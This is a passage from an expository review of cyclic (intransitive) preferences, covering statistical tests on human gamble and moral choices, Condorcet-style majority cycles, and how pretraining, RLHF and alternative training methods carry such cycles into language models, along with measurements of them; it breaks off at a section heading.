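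This method has produced better evidence of cyclic preferences than Tversky's data did. Birnbaum (2020) applied it in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* to an experiment in which 100 people chose twice between gambles from 11 sets of three. Three sets showed convincing evidence of cyclic preferences, and on average across all 11, an estimated 18% of people had one particular cycle. David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna had designed the gambles to produce cycles in people who choose whichever gamble is more likely to give the larger prize, but this cycle ran in the opposite direction.

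In the set with the strongest evidence, one gamble paid £15, £15 or £3 with equal probability, another always paid £10, and the third paid £27, £5 or £5. The unexpected cycle appeared in 59 people's answers in the first round and 39 people's in the second, and 26 people gave it both times. Under Birnbaum's model, an estimated 51% of participants truly had this cyclic preference. But participants ranked the gambles between the two rounds, which may have changed their preferences, and the model fitted this set poorly. The exact figure is therefore doubtful, although 26 repeated cycles would be hard to explain as independent mistakes by people with transitive preferences.

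Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, tested 22 people over 30 sessions, asking each question twice per session. Seven showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least some of the time, and 14 showed evidence that their preferences had changed between sessions. The same person can therefore have both cyclic and changing preferences, and may move between a ranking and a cycle.

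These changes also matter for the triangle-inequality test, because the statistical method used by Regenwetter and colleagues treats each answer as an independent draw. Birnbaum reanalyzed the data from their 18 students and found that 15 of them gave more similar answers in nearby repetitions than in distant ones, which suggests that their preferences drifted during the experiment. One student who passed the test showed a cycle in 12 of 20 repetitions, preferring C to B, D to C, E to D, and B to E. Birnbaum cautions that this could still be chance, because there were five ways to pick four gambles from the set.

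Asking each question in a fresh conversation avoids drift, because a model's answer in one conversation can't affect its answer in another. But it rules out Birnbaum's method, which needs several answers given under the same preference. There is then no reason to group one answer about A and B with any particular answer about B and C. Asking all the questions in one conversation would restore the grouping, but the model could then adjust its later answers to fit its earlier ones.

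### Evidence from response times

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use response times to separate cyclic preferences from noise. People generally decide faster when they have a stronger preference, and make more mistakes when they are nearly indifferent. Mistakes should therefore tend to be slow. Their test for a preference for A over B is that, for every time limit t,

P(A over B) × F_A(t) ≥ P(B over A) × F_B(t)

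where F_A(t) is the share of the person's choices of A made within the limit, and F_B(t) is the same for B. In other words, whatever the time limit, the person must have chosen A within it at least as often as B.

If faster choices reflect stronger preferences, this condition means that the person favours A on average, even if the noise is lopsided. Transitive preferences can't favour A over B, B over C, and C over A on average. If the options have scores a, b and c at a given moment, then

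(a − b) + (b − c) + (c − a) = 0

This is true for any scores, so it is also true on average if the scores change from one moment to the next. The three average differences therefore can't all be positive. Finding all three preferences, with at least one of them strict, rules out both a mixture of orderings and a single ranking with errors.

The adviser's choices show how the test could separate a mixture from a true cycle. She usually picks the alumni centre over the library. On Wednesdays, though, the library is next door and the alumni centre is the furthest of the three places, so she picks the library, and she should do so quickly because the choice is easy. Someone with a truly cyclic preference who picked the library by mistake should usually be slow.

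Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the test to two existing experiments on gambles, with 60 and 30 participants. One participant in the smaller experiment chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 in 65% of trials, and the 38% chance over a 35% chance of $450 in 90% of trials. But this person chose the 35% chance over the 41% chance in 60% of trials. The response times confirmed all three preferences, so they formed a cycle. Another participant's most common choices also formed a cycle, but the response times confirmed only two of the three preferences.

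Among loops of gambles in which response times established every preference, an average of 19% per person were cyclic in the larger experiment and 14% in the smaller. The test also confirmed some of the cycles in people's most common choices, an average of 19% in the larger experiment and 40% in the smaller. The other cycles could be due to either noise or cyclic preferences.

These results depend on faster choices reflecting stronger preferences. If the adviser were in a hurry on Mondays, for example, she might choose quickly that day even when her preference was weak. The data are also limited, since each person in the smaller experiment made only 20 choices per pair. The method would not transfer directly to a language model that answers with a single letter, because such a model typically does as much computation for an easy choice as for a hard one.

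How an experimenter presents the options can also affect how often people's preferences cycle. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) reports violations of transitivity using the statistical method that Regenwetter and colleagues recommend, but transitivity was much more common when the presentation made it easier to evaluate each option as a whole. A model's cycle rate could therefore differ from a person's partly because the options were presented to them differently.

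## Cycles in human moral choices, person by person and by majority

Psychologists have looked for cycles in choices between gambles far more often than in moral choices. *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* reports what it calls the first mathematically correct test of whether moral preferences are transitive. It studied 28 people individually and compared three explanations of each person's choices: a single ranking with errors, a single ranking with strictly limited errors, and a mixture of orderings.

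Everyone's choices fitted both a single ranking with errors and a mixture of orderings, so nobody's answers required a cyclic preference to explain them. The single ranking performed poorly once the researchers limited the error rate, so people must have changed their answers fairly often. The mixture did better in a Bayesian comparison, which favours models that fit the data while permitting fewer outcomes. With three options, the mixture permits 67% of all possible combinations of choice rates, while a single ranking with error rates below one-half permits 75%.

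A sample of 28 people can show that cyclic preferences are not very common, but it is too small to show that they are rare. If one person in ten had a cyclic preference that the test could detect, a random sample of 28 would include none of them only about 5% of the time. If the figure were one in twenty, the sample would include none 24% of the time. Birnbaum's objection also applies, because a test that uses only the overall choice rate for each pair can find no cycles in someone whose preferences often cycle.

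People often change their answers, so it is risky to count cycles in a questionnaire they fill in only once. Someone who has a single ranking but answers each pair wrongly 30% of the time would show a cycle on 21% of triples, not far below the 25% for coin flips. A human cycle rate from one pass through the questions can therefore be compared with a model's rate from one pass, but not with the rate from the model's most probable answers.

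### Compromises and forced choices

In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) tested a much larger group and let people compromise. Their 1,745 participants read about a war that one country was certain to win. Bombing the other country's civilians would end the war sooner and save soldiers on both sides. In one scenario, participants could sacrifice no civilians and lose 6 million soldiers, sacrifice 3 million civilians and lose no soldiers, or choose one of two combinations in between.

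Each person answered 21 such scenarios, which varied the number of soldiers at risk and the number of soldiers each civilian death would save. Everyone answered them twice. In one version both the civilians and the soldiers were unwilling participants in the war, and in the other either the civilians supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

The researchers checked the answers against the generalized axiom of revealed preference, a standard of consistency from economics. They assumed that a person considers the outcome they choose at least as good as every other available outcome, and that saving more people from one group without losing any from the other is always better. Answers satisfy the axiom if these comparisons don't form a cycle.

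Two scenarios are enough for a violation. Suppose someone saves 6 million soldiers and no civilians when they could have saved 4 million soldiers and 1 million civilians. In another scenario, the same person saves 3 million soldiers and 1 million civilians when they could have saved 7 million soldiers and no civilians. Each outcome in the following list is then at least as good as the next, and the list ends where it began:

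- 6 million soldiers
- 4 million soldiers and 1 million civilians
- 3 million soldiers and 1 million civilians
- 7 million soldiers
- 6 million soldiers

A person could commit up to 152 violations over the 21 scenarios, and simulated respondents who answered at random committed a median of 61. Yet 71% of participants committed none when both groups were unwilling, as did 77% when the civilians supported the war and 78% when the soldiers had volunteered.

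When both groups were unwilling, 17% of participants saved every soldier in all 21 scenarios and 14% spared every civilian. Anyone who follows either rule will have no violations. Among the other participants, about 58% had no violations, compared with 1% of random respondents.

Guzmán and colleagues also created composite respondents by drawing the answer to each scenario separately from the participants' answers. Most participants were perfectly consistent, but the composites committed a median of 45 violations, and at most 1% of them committed none.

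At the group level, the researchers described a "representative agent" who gives the participants' average answer to every scenario, and they fitted a single ranking to those averages. However, an average does not show which of two outcomes most people would choose.

When both groups were unwilling, 64% of participants chose a compromise at least once. A pairwise choice between two extremes doesn't allow a compromise. Flanigan and Si (2026) argue in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that forcing a decision can make people look inconsistent. A person may want both to save as many people as possible and to protect their family, without a settled way to weigh one against the other. If they must choose between their mother and a thousand other people, they may answer arbitrarily.

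Flanigan and Si also point out that some moral priorities concern a whole set of decisions, such as a wish to avoid disproportionate harm to protected groups. Someone with such a priority can hold a coherent view and still give intransitive answers. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to share risk equally among three groups might deliberately choose to spare A rather than B, B rather than C, and C rather than A. This cycle spares each group once, whereas any ranking spares one group twice and another never.

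### The London experiment at both levels

The experiment by Voorhoeve and colleagues provides both individual and majority preferences on the same moral options. They recruited 82 people through University College London, 72% of them students. Each participant faced 16 choices three times. Ten covered every pair from a set of five treatment programmes, and five involved programmes that differed more sharply. The last was a test of attention in which one programme treated more people and gave each of them a larger gain. The researchers excluded the three people who picked the worse programme at least twice, leaving 79.

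| Programme | Patients | Gain for each | Total gain | Programmes it beats, with its share of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 | 0.05 | 2.40 | B (58.2%) |
| B | 27 | 0.09 | 2.43 | C (54.4%) |
| C | 19 | 0.13 | 2.47 | A (58.2%), D (51.9%) |
| D | 15 | 0.17 | 2.55 | A (68.4%), B (75.9%) |
| E | 12 | 0.22 | 2.64 | A (77.2%), B (69.6%), C (75.9%), D (62.0%) |

Majorities preferred programme E to each of the others, so the group has a clear favourite, and the three majority cycles are among the other four programmes. Going down the table, each programme helps people in worse health than the one before and produces a larger total gain. Majorities nevertheless preferred A to B, B to C, and C to D, which Voorhoeve and colleagues consider contrary to every leading theory of distributive justice. They attribute these choices to a similarity heuristic, which leads to cycles in one particular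 direction. People using it ignore small differences in health gain but not large ones, much as with Tversky's gambles.

Of the 79 participants, 32 had at least one cycle in their own preferences. The similarity heuristic could explain the cycle's direction for 28 of them (35.4% of all participants) but not for the other four (5.1%). Voorhoeve and colleagues argue that random mistakes would produce both directions equally often, and a statistical test rejected random mistakes as the explanation.

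Two-fifths of the participants cycled themselves, so the majority cycles are not a pure case of Condorcet's paradox. Recounting the votes without them would show whether disagreement among transitive people was enough to produce the majority cycles. Voorhoeve and colleagues published tables of how participants' answers to different questions were related, and these are enough to answer this question for one set of three programmes.

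In that set, majorities preferred B to C, C to D, and D to B. Of the 43 people who preferred B to C, 31 preferred C to D and 26 preferred D to B. Those two numbers add up to 57, so at least 14 of the 43 people held both preferences and therefore had the whole cycle themselves. The majority for C over D was only 41 to 38. Without the people who cycled, at most 27 people would prefer C to D. At least 36 would still prefer D to C, because at most two people had the reverse cycle, so the majority preference would reverse and the majority cycle would disappear.

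At least 18% of the group had the cycle themselves, but the majority percentages alone could not have shown this. They add up to 182% (54.4 + 51.9 + 75.9), which is below the limit of 200% for a group of transitive people, so a transitive group could have produced the same votes.

The same tables don't settle whether the majority cycle through A, B and C would disappear without the participants whose own preferences were cyclic. Between 4 and 18 people preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. The majority for B over C was 43 to 36, so removing all the cyclic participants would end the majority cycle only if the people with this cycle outnumbered those with the reverse cycle by at least seven. Voorhoeve and colleagues have published a spreadsheet of each participant's choices, so other researchers could do the full recount.

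### Why the individual results differ

If 40.5% of people had cyclic preferences that a test could detect, the chance that a random sample of 28 would include none of them is less than one in a million. The London experiment and *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* therefore can't be measuring the same thing. One likely reason for the difference is that Voorhoeve and colleagues chose programmes they expected to make people cycle.

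They also used a looser standard, going by each person's more common answer, whereas the 28-person study tested whether someone's choices departed from transitivity by more than chance would allow. Three repetitions are too few to establish much about an individual. Even someone who chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A every time could be picking one of Condorcet's three rankings at random for each answer, since that would produce the same nine answers 2.6% of the time.

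Mistakes may account for some of the London cycles, and they can produce more cycles in one direction than in the other. Suppose someone always wants to help the worse-off patients, and so ranks the programmes C, B, A. Neighbouring programmes are hard to tell apart, so this person errs 30% of the time on those pairs but only 5% of the time on A against C. If they chose three times between each pair, their more common answers would form the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A about 4.6% of the time and the reverse cycle about 0.4% of the time. The imbalance between the two directions is therefore weaker evidence against mistakes than Voorhoeve and colleagues suggest.

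Still, mistakes are unlikely to be the main cause. A rate of 4.6% is far below the 18% or more who cycled on B, C and D. When the researchers asked participants to explain in writing their choice between A and B, 40.5% mentioned the small difference in health gain. One person who preferred A noted that it helped 21 more people and that the difference in severity was only 0.04.

The pattern also does not look like wavering between two simple moral rules. Someone who sometimes favoured the larger group of patients and sometimes the worse-off group would choose the larger group at the same rate in every pair, but the participants as a whole chose it much more often when the programmes were neighbours. For example, 54.4% preferred B to C, and only 24.1% preferred B to D.

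The 40.5% figure is the share of participants who had at least one cycle (32 of 79), not the share of triples that were cyclic. Each of those 32 people had between one and five cyclic triples out of ten, so the average rate across all 79 participants is between 4% and 20%. The majority relation has two cyclic triples out of ten, or 20%. The individual average could match that only if nearly all of the 32 had five cyclic triples, the maximum possible.

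The true average is probably much closer to the lower limit. *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research* reports that about 60% of 94 students who compared motives in pairs had no violations of transitivity, almost the same as in London. The average violation rate was 4%. The students could also call two motives equally important, so the two experiments aren't strictly comparable.

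### What pooled moral surveys can measure

The largest collections of moral choices have many respondents but few answers from each. According to *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), the Moral Machine gathered roughly forty million decisions from users in over two hundred countries. A typical session has 13 dilemmas. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) uses an earlier version of the data, with 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people, or about 14 per person.

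A person's answers can reveal a cycle only if they cover all three pairs of the same three options. If every dilemma compared two characters drawn at random from 50, only about one person in forty would complete such a triple in 14 questions. This is much less likely in real sessions, because the dilemmas set different groups of characters against each other and vary other details, such as whether there is a traffic signal. Even a completed triple would contain only one answer per pair, so researchers could not tell a cyclic preference from a mistake.

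Pooled answers give precise majorities. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) reports results for dilemmas between a large man and an athletic man, one in the car and the other in its path, with no traffic signal. When the large man was in the car, 18% of 17,222 answers were to save him. When the athletic man was in the car, 45% of 17,444 answers were to save him. At these sample sizes, the standard error of each percentage is less than half a point, so chance could reverse only very close votes.

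The example also shows that a majority relation depends on how researchers define the options. A majority saved the athletic man when he was in the road, but saved the large man when the two swapped positions. Pooling both versions would give the athletic man about 64% of the votes, which would hide the change of winner. If researchers measured some pairs of characters mainly in one position and other pairs mainly in the other, they could find a majority cycle caused by the characters' positions rather than by anyone's ranking of them.

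Pooled percentages can sometimes prove that some individuals have cycles. If everyone is transitive, the three majorities around a possible cycle can add up to at most 200%, so a total of 210% means that at least 10% of the population must have the cycle. This assumes that each person has fixed preferences and that the same population answered every pair. A total below 200%, like the one for B, C and D in London, doesn't show whether anyone has the cycle.

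Researchers often fill in the missing individual answers with a statistical model, but the usual models cannot represent cycles. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* fits a separate model to each of its 1.3 million voters and simulates every choice from complete rankings drawn from that model. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) treats a dilemma as a trade-off between values and uses a group's preferences to help infer those of its members, so a person's estimated values partly reflect other people's answers. Neither method provides evidence that real individuals' moral preferences are transitive.

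*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) represents each country in the Moral Machine data by 24 weights, one for each moral feature of a dilemma. The weights give each outcome a score, and the country's simulated vote goes to the outcome with the higher score. A country's simulated choices therefore can't cycle, even if the majority choices of its actual respondents did. A vote among the countries could still cycle, because their weights differ.

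Pooled answers also cannot show whether rankings vary within people or between them, which limits what can be learned from the mixture of orderings that Chawla and colleagues fitted to human Moral Machine choices. Separating these possibilities requires repeated answers from the same people. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) notes that researchers typically give each participant a moral survey only once. In its ten sessions over two weeks, participants answered the same questions, in a different order each time, about which of two patients should receive a kidney. The study was designed to measure stability, but the same design could measure cycles in both individual and majority choices if the questions included every pair from a set of patients.

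Apart from the London experiment, no published set of moral choices appears to have results for both individual and majority cycles on the same options. A related study, *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025), found that 69 of 76 participants were perfectly transitive when they chose between ways of dividing a budget, but the options were not moral dilemmas and the result covers only individuals.

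Other moral surveys ask for ratings, and researchers could convert these into pairwise preferences, as Barbaro and Kurella did for elections. The converted preferences might not match what the same people would choose from each pair. *Moral preference reversals* (2024) reports that people's moral judgements can completely reverse from one task to another, and *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* found reversals in how ethical people judged different treatments to be. A majority relation derived from ratings is therefore a doubtful baseline for a model that has to pick one of two options.

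## How one model carries many people's judgements

People's judgements enter a language model at two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text that a very large number of people wrote. In preference training, developers adjust the model using the choices of annotators who compare its responses. Chawla and colleagues argue that both stages build many perspectives into one model, which they call a "parliament of thoughts". When people's disagreements produce a majority cycle, pretraining can preserve the cycle, while preference training can remove or exaggerate it.

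### Pretraining matches proportions

During pretraining, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose 60% of the texts that discuss a certain choice go on to favour A, and 40% go on to favour B. If the model gives A a probability of q, its average penalty is

−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)

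The average penalty is lowest, at about 0.67, when the model gives A a probability of q = 0.6. At q = 0.9, it is 0.98. An ideal pretrained model therefore reproduces the proportion of texts on each side instead of always giving the more popular answer.

This calculation treats each pair of options separately. If equal numbers of the texts came from people with each of Condorcet's three rankings, the model would learn to pick A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. Its most probable answers would then form a cycle.

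Pretraining also encourages consistency within a document. An author who prefers A to B and B to C will usually prefer A to C, so a model predicts the text better if it uses the author's earlier statements. The same model can therefore reproduce one person's transitive preferences within a document while reproducing a majority's cyclic preferences across many documents.

The proportions are of texts rather than people, so someone who writes a thousand posts about self-driving cars counts a thousand times and someone who writes none doesn't count. A model that matched its training text perfectly could still differ from a survey of the public.

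### One score for many annotators

The standard method of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fit a reward model to annotators' choices between responses to the same prompt, and then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. If r is a response's score, the usual formula for the probability that an annotator prefers A to B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

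*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows why this formula cannot fit a population split equally among Condorcet's three rankings. A two-thirds preference requires a score difference of log 2 (about 0.69), so the three differences around the cycle would have to add up to about 2.08. But, as in the response-time test, the differences always add up to zero. The reward model fits best when it gives all three responses the same score, which predicts an even split on every pair.

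Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, scores can agree with the majority on every pair only if the majority's preferences have no cycle, so a different scoring formula would not help when there is one. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the annotators' choices, a method called direct preference optimization. Dong and colleagues show that this method has the same problem because it still fits an implicit score for each response.

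A reward model may also fail to tell some responses apart, which hides any cycle among them. When Dong and colleagues used more detailed representations of jokes and types of sushi, less of the reward model's error came from failing to tell options apart and more came from comparisons that no set of scores could fit. Comparisons can be impossible to fit without containing a majority cycle, because any violation of strong stochastic transitivity rules out a perfect fit.

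### Ranking by average win rate

The scores always rank the responses, even when the majority's preferences are cyclic. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the ranking follows the average share of annotators who prefer a response to each of the others. This is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count.

The best-fitting scores make each response's average predicted win rate equal to its average actual win rate. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against every rival, so its average actual win rate must also be higher. The reward model has no record of who made each choice, so a 60% preference has the same effect on it whether annotators disagree with each other or individual annotators change their minds.

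The votes in the London experiment show how this removes a cycle. Suppose annotators with the same preferences as the participants compared the five treatment programmes as answers to a single prompt. The average win rates would be:

| Programme | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| E | 71.2% |
| D | 57.6% |
| C | 44.9% |
| A | 38.6% |
| B | 37.7% |

The reward model would therefore rank the programmes E, D, C, A, B. This ranking contradicts the majorities who preferred B to C and C to D, and it contains none of the majority cycles.

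Ranking responses by average win rate can contradict the majority even when there is no cycle. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two annotators rank three responses 1, 2, 3, and three annotators rank them 3, 1, 2. A majority prefers response 3 to each of the others, but its average win rate is only 60%, compared with 70% for response 1, which nobody ranks last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that rewarding broad acceptability in this way may help explain why some models feel like "the safe average".

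The result of Siththaranjan and colleagues assumes unlimited data, an equal chance of comparing every pair, and a reward model that can give any response any score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a reward model restricted to linear functions of a response's features cannot implement the Borda count. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the choice of pairs also matters. If annotators with Condorcet's three rankings compared only A with B and B with C, the scores would rank the responses A, B, C and predict that 80% of annotators prefer A to C, when only a third do.

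### When preference training keeps a cycle

These results concern several responses to one prompt, whereas a researcher looking for cycles usually asks three separate questions, each with two possible answers. Because a response's score depends on the prompt, a reward model can score "A" above "B" on one question, "B" above "C" on another, and "C" above "A" on the third without contradiction. Preference training removes the cycle only if what the model learns from comparing all the options together carries over to the separate questions.

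If it does not carry over, preference training can make the cycle stronger. Liu and colleagues describe RLHF as maximizing the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model, with a coefficient τ that sets the penalty's size. The best solution multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/τ), where r is the response's score, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

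Suppose the original model and the annotators both favour one of two answers by two to one. With τ = 0.5, training raises the odds of the more popular answer from 2 to 8 (2 × 2²), so the model gives that answer 89% of the time. With τ = 0.1, the model gives it more than 99.9% of the time.

This complicates the test based on the sizes of majorities. In this example, the three choice probabilities around the cycle are 89% each and add up to 267%, well above the 200% limit for a group of transitive people. The annotators are all transitive, but training has exaggerated their majorities enough to push the total over the limit. A total above 200% therefore shows that a model is not a faithful copy of a transitive population, but the model could still have learned its cycle from one.

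### Training methods that allow for cycles

Liu and colleagues recommend an alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, which estimates the probability that annotators prefer one response to another instead of scoring each response. It then looks for a mix of responses that would win at least half the time, on average, against any other response. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) connects this to the maximal lottery, a voting rule that can choose at random among several options instead of breaking a cycle arbitrarily.

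If a majority prefers one response to each of the others, the method always chooses that response. Liu and colleagues prove that otherwise it alternates between at least three responses. With the London votes, it would always choose programme E. Without E, it would choose C about 80% of the time, D 14% and B 6%, although D would have the highest average win rate. The majority cycle would then appear as variation in the model's answers to one open question.

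*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a cyclic component to the reward model. In the simplest version, each response has a score and a position on a circle. A response gains an advantage over those up to half a turn away in one direction and a disadvantage against those in the other. Three responses with equal scores, spaced evenly around the circle, can therefore each beat the next.

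This model learned artificial data in which three responses formed a cycle and a fourth beat them all. On RewardBench 2, which tests whether reward models can pick the best of four responses, it scored 57.6% with one base model and 71.0% with another, while the best alternatives scored 56.4% and 70.1%. These small gains are weak evidence that real annotators' preferences are cyclic. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cyclic component may have learned some of the ordinary ranking. The benchmark also mostly tests skills such as factual accuracy and mathematics rather than moral choices.

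### Three ways of asking an ideal mimic

A model that imitated a population perfectly would answer as a randomly chosen member in each new conversation and keep that person's preferences until the conversation ended. Researchers could ask it about all three pairs in one conversation, ask about each pair in a separate conversation and combine the answers, or find its most probable answers.

Suppose the population is split equally among the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. Within a single conversation, the model never produces a cycle, because it follows one person's ranking.

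In fresh conversations, each answer can reflect a different person's judgement. The model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A with probability 2/3 each, so it produces that cycle with probability (2/3)³, or 8/27. It produces the reverse cycle with probability (1/3)³, or 1/27. The total probability of a cycle is therefore 9/27, or one-third. The most probable answers to the three questions always form a cycle, because each preference has a two-thirds majority.

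Now suppose 60% of the population ranks the options ABC and 40% ranks them CBA. The model still never cycles in one conversation. In fresh conversations, it picks A over B and B over C with probability 0.6 each, and C over A with probability 0.4. The probability of a cycle in either direction is

(0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4) + (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.144 + 0.096 = 24%

The most probable answers fit the ranking ABC, so they contain no cycle. Fresh conversations still produce a cycle almost a quarter of the time, even though neither the individuals nor the majority has cyclic preferences.

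A population in which some individuals cycle can produce the opposite of Condorcet's pattern. Suppose two-thirds of people rank the options ABC, and the rest prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Everyone prefers A to B and B to C, so the answers form a cycle exactly when the last one is C over A, which has a probability of one-third.

| Population | One conversation | Fresh conversations | Most probable answers |
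|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds ABC, BCA and CAB | 0% | 33.3% | 100% |
| 60% ABC, 40% CBA | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| Two-thirds ABC, one-third cyclic | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% |

The way researchers ask the questions thus determines which human quantity the model's cycles resemble. An ideal mimic's cycle rate within one conversation matches the average individual cycle rate, and its most probable answers match the majority relation. When researchers ask each question once, in a fresh conversation, the answers correspond to those of a composite respondent rather than an individual or the majority. Guzmán and colleagues created such respondents by drawing each answer separately from their participants.

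More fresh conversations would improve the estimates of the choice probabilities, but they could not reveal the individual cycle rate. Birnbaum's example of two imaginary people shows that the same probabilities can come from preferences that never cycle or from preferences that always do.

A model that perfectly mimicked the London participants' votes would cycle on an average of about 22% of triples in fresh conversations, compared with 20% in its most probable answers and probably far fewer in one conversation. The first two figures are close only by coincidence. The model's most probable answers would always cycle on the same two of the ten triples, while in fresh conversations it could cycle on any of them.

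### How closely real models match people

Real models reproduce people's judgements imperfectly. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compared ten models with people on 1,618 personal dilemmas from an online forum. For each dilemma, they collected as many judgements from a model as they had from people, and compared how often the model and the people judged the behaviour acceptable. The average difference was about 25 percentage points for the GPT models and 28 for the Claude models. Giving the models demographic profiles to imitate did not improve on the best results.

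The models matched people well when nearly everyone agreed. On the most divided dilemmas, the average difference between the GPT models and people rose to about 34 points, and models often gave the same judgement almost every time. The models' explanations also concentrated on fewer values, with the ten most common making up 81.6% of the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people. Some of the difference in judgements may have arisen because the models read rewritten versions of the dilemmas, while people had judged the originals.

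This pattern matters for majority cycles, which tend to occur where people disagree. If each person's preferences are transitive, the three majorities in a cycle average at most two-thirds, so an error of 25 points could easily reverse one of them. A model might therefore miss a cycle that exists in the population or produce one that doesn't exist there.

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) found a similar lack of variety in pairwise choices. They showed models 14 pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants, and asked which patient in each pair should receive a kidney. Across the pairs, 17.3% of people's answers went against the majority, while each model gave its own less common answer only 0.2% to 6.2% of the time. Dickerson and colleagues defend comparing one model with many people because a single deployed model may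 answer the same kind of question repeatedly.

When a model's answers vary this little, asking it in fresh conversations gives almost the same results as taking its most probable answers. If a model gives each of the three answers in a cycle 97% of the time, asking each question once in a fresh conversation produces the cycle 91% of the time. The model's cycle rate is then a poor measure of how much people in the population disagree.

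Dickerson and colleagues also used data from 289 people who had each compared every pair from a set of eight patient profiles. Such data could provide both individual and majority baselines. But the main comparison with models ranks the profiles by win rate, which always produces an order and so cannot reveal a cycle.

Additional training can bring models closer to people. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, and in the best result, a model's accuracy in predicting people's choices rose from 58% to 77%. This accuracy measures individual predictions, so it does not show that the model reproduces the population's majorities. Developers have since replaced most of the models in both studies, and newer ones may match people more or less closely.

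### Reasoning and earlier answers

Researchers sometimes set the temperature to zero to find a model's most probable answer. This works if the model answers immediately with a single token, but it can fail if the model reasons first. Suppose a model begins by discussing the patients' ages 40% of the time, their dependants 30% of the time, and their health 30% of the time. It chooses A if it starts with age, and B if it starts with dependants or health. At a temperature of zero, the model always starts with age and chooses A, even though B is more probable, at 60%.

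In practice, a model can still give different answers to the same question at a temperature of zero. In ten runs of one kidney question at that setting, DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before answering, chose one patient twice and the other eight times. Repeated sampling at the model's normal temperature is therefore a more reliable way to find its most probable answer.

Asking all the questions in one conversation has a different problem. An ideal mimic uses its earlier answers to stay with one person's preferences, but a real model may only be keeping its answers consistent with what it has already written. When Dickerson and colleagues removed the earlier questions and answers, Claude 3.5 Haiku's preferred patient changed in five of the 14 pairs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's never changed. The experiment does not show whether removing the questions or removing the answers caused the changes.

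Changing the order of the questions could help distinguish a faithful mimic from a model that only keeps its answers consistent. With Condorcet's population, a faithful mimic would follow the ranking ABC in one-third of conversations, whatever the order. Suppose another model answered the first two questions independently, with the same choice probabilities as the population, and then made its last answer consistent with them. If the first two questions were A against B and B against C, it would follow ABC in 2/3 × 2/3, or 44%, of conversations. If they were B against C and C against A, it would follow BCA in 44% of conversations instead. Neither model would produce a cycle, but only the faithful mimic's answers would show how common each ranking is among people.

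## Intransitivity measured in language models

The evidence for a "parliament of thoughts" comes from seven models that anyone can download: DeepSeek-R1 14B, gpt-oss-20b, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B, OLMo 3 7B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Qwen 3.6 35B. With 7 to 35 billion parameters, all seven are small by current standards. Chawla and colleagues gave each model four tasks with 50 options each, which makes 1,225 pairs per task. Two tasks call for judgement: picking the funnier of two jokes, and picking which of two Moral Machine characters to sacrifice. The other two have correct answers: which of two American cities has more people, and which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life.

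In the Moral Machine task, each option combines a type of pedestrian with a crossing signal, so an athlete who crosses legally and one who crosses against the light are separate options. The model saw each pair of options in four wordings and both orders, which made eight conditions per pair. Some wordings gave the model a role to play, and all of them asked whom to sacrifice rather than whom to save.

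### A test for a single ranking

Chawla and colleagues first tested whether one ranking with random noise could explain the answers. They ordered the options by average win rate and went through every triple. If A has the highest average win rate of the three and C the lowest, the triple's deficit is

max(max(P(A over B), P(B over C)) − P(A over C), 0)

If a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, strong stochastic transitivity requires it to pick A over C at least 80% of the time. A model that picks A over C only 60% of the time has a deficit of 20 percentage points. It still picks A over C more often than not, so its preferences contain no cycle. The average deficit therefore doesn't measure how often cycles occur.

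Limited samples produce some deficit by chance. To estimate how much, the researchers fitted a curve that uses the gap between two options' average win rates to predict how often one beats the other. The curve can have any shape as long as a wider gap never lowers the probability. They simulated 1,000 sets of answers from each curve and compared the simulated deficits with the real one.

The real deficit was significantly larger for nearly every combination of model and task. Mixing different wordings and orders could have caused this, so the researchers repeated the test within each of the eight conditions. The excess was still significant at the 5% level every time.

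These results count against the narrow kind of random utility model, in which each option has a fixed score and all options have the same noise. A respondent with one ranking can also violate strong stochastic transitivity if errors are more likely on some pairs than others, so these violations alone do not establish Chawla and colleagues' broader conclusion that no single ordering can explain the answers. The cycle of athlete, executive and old woman is better evidence against a single ranking, because errors on fewer than half the answers could not produce it. The published results give average deficits and do not show how common such cycles are.

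### Fitting several rankings

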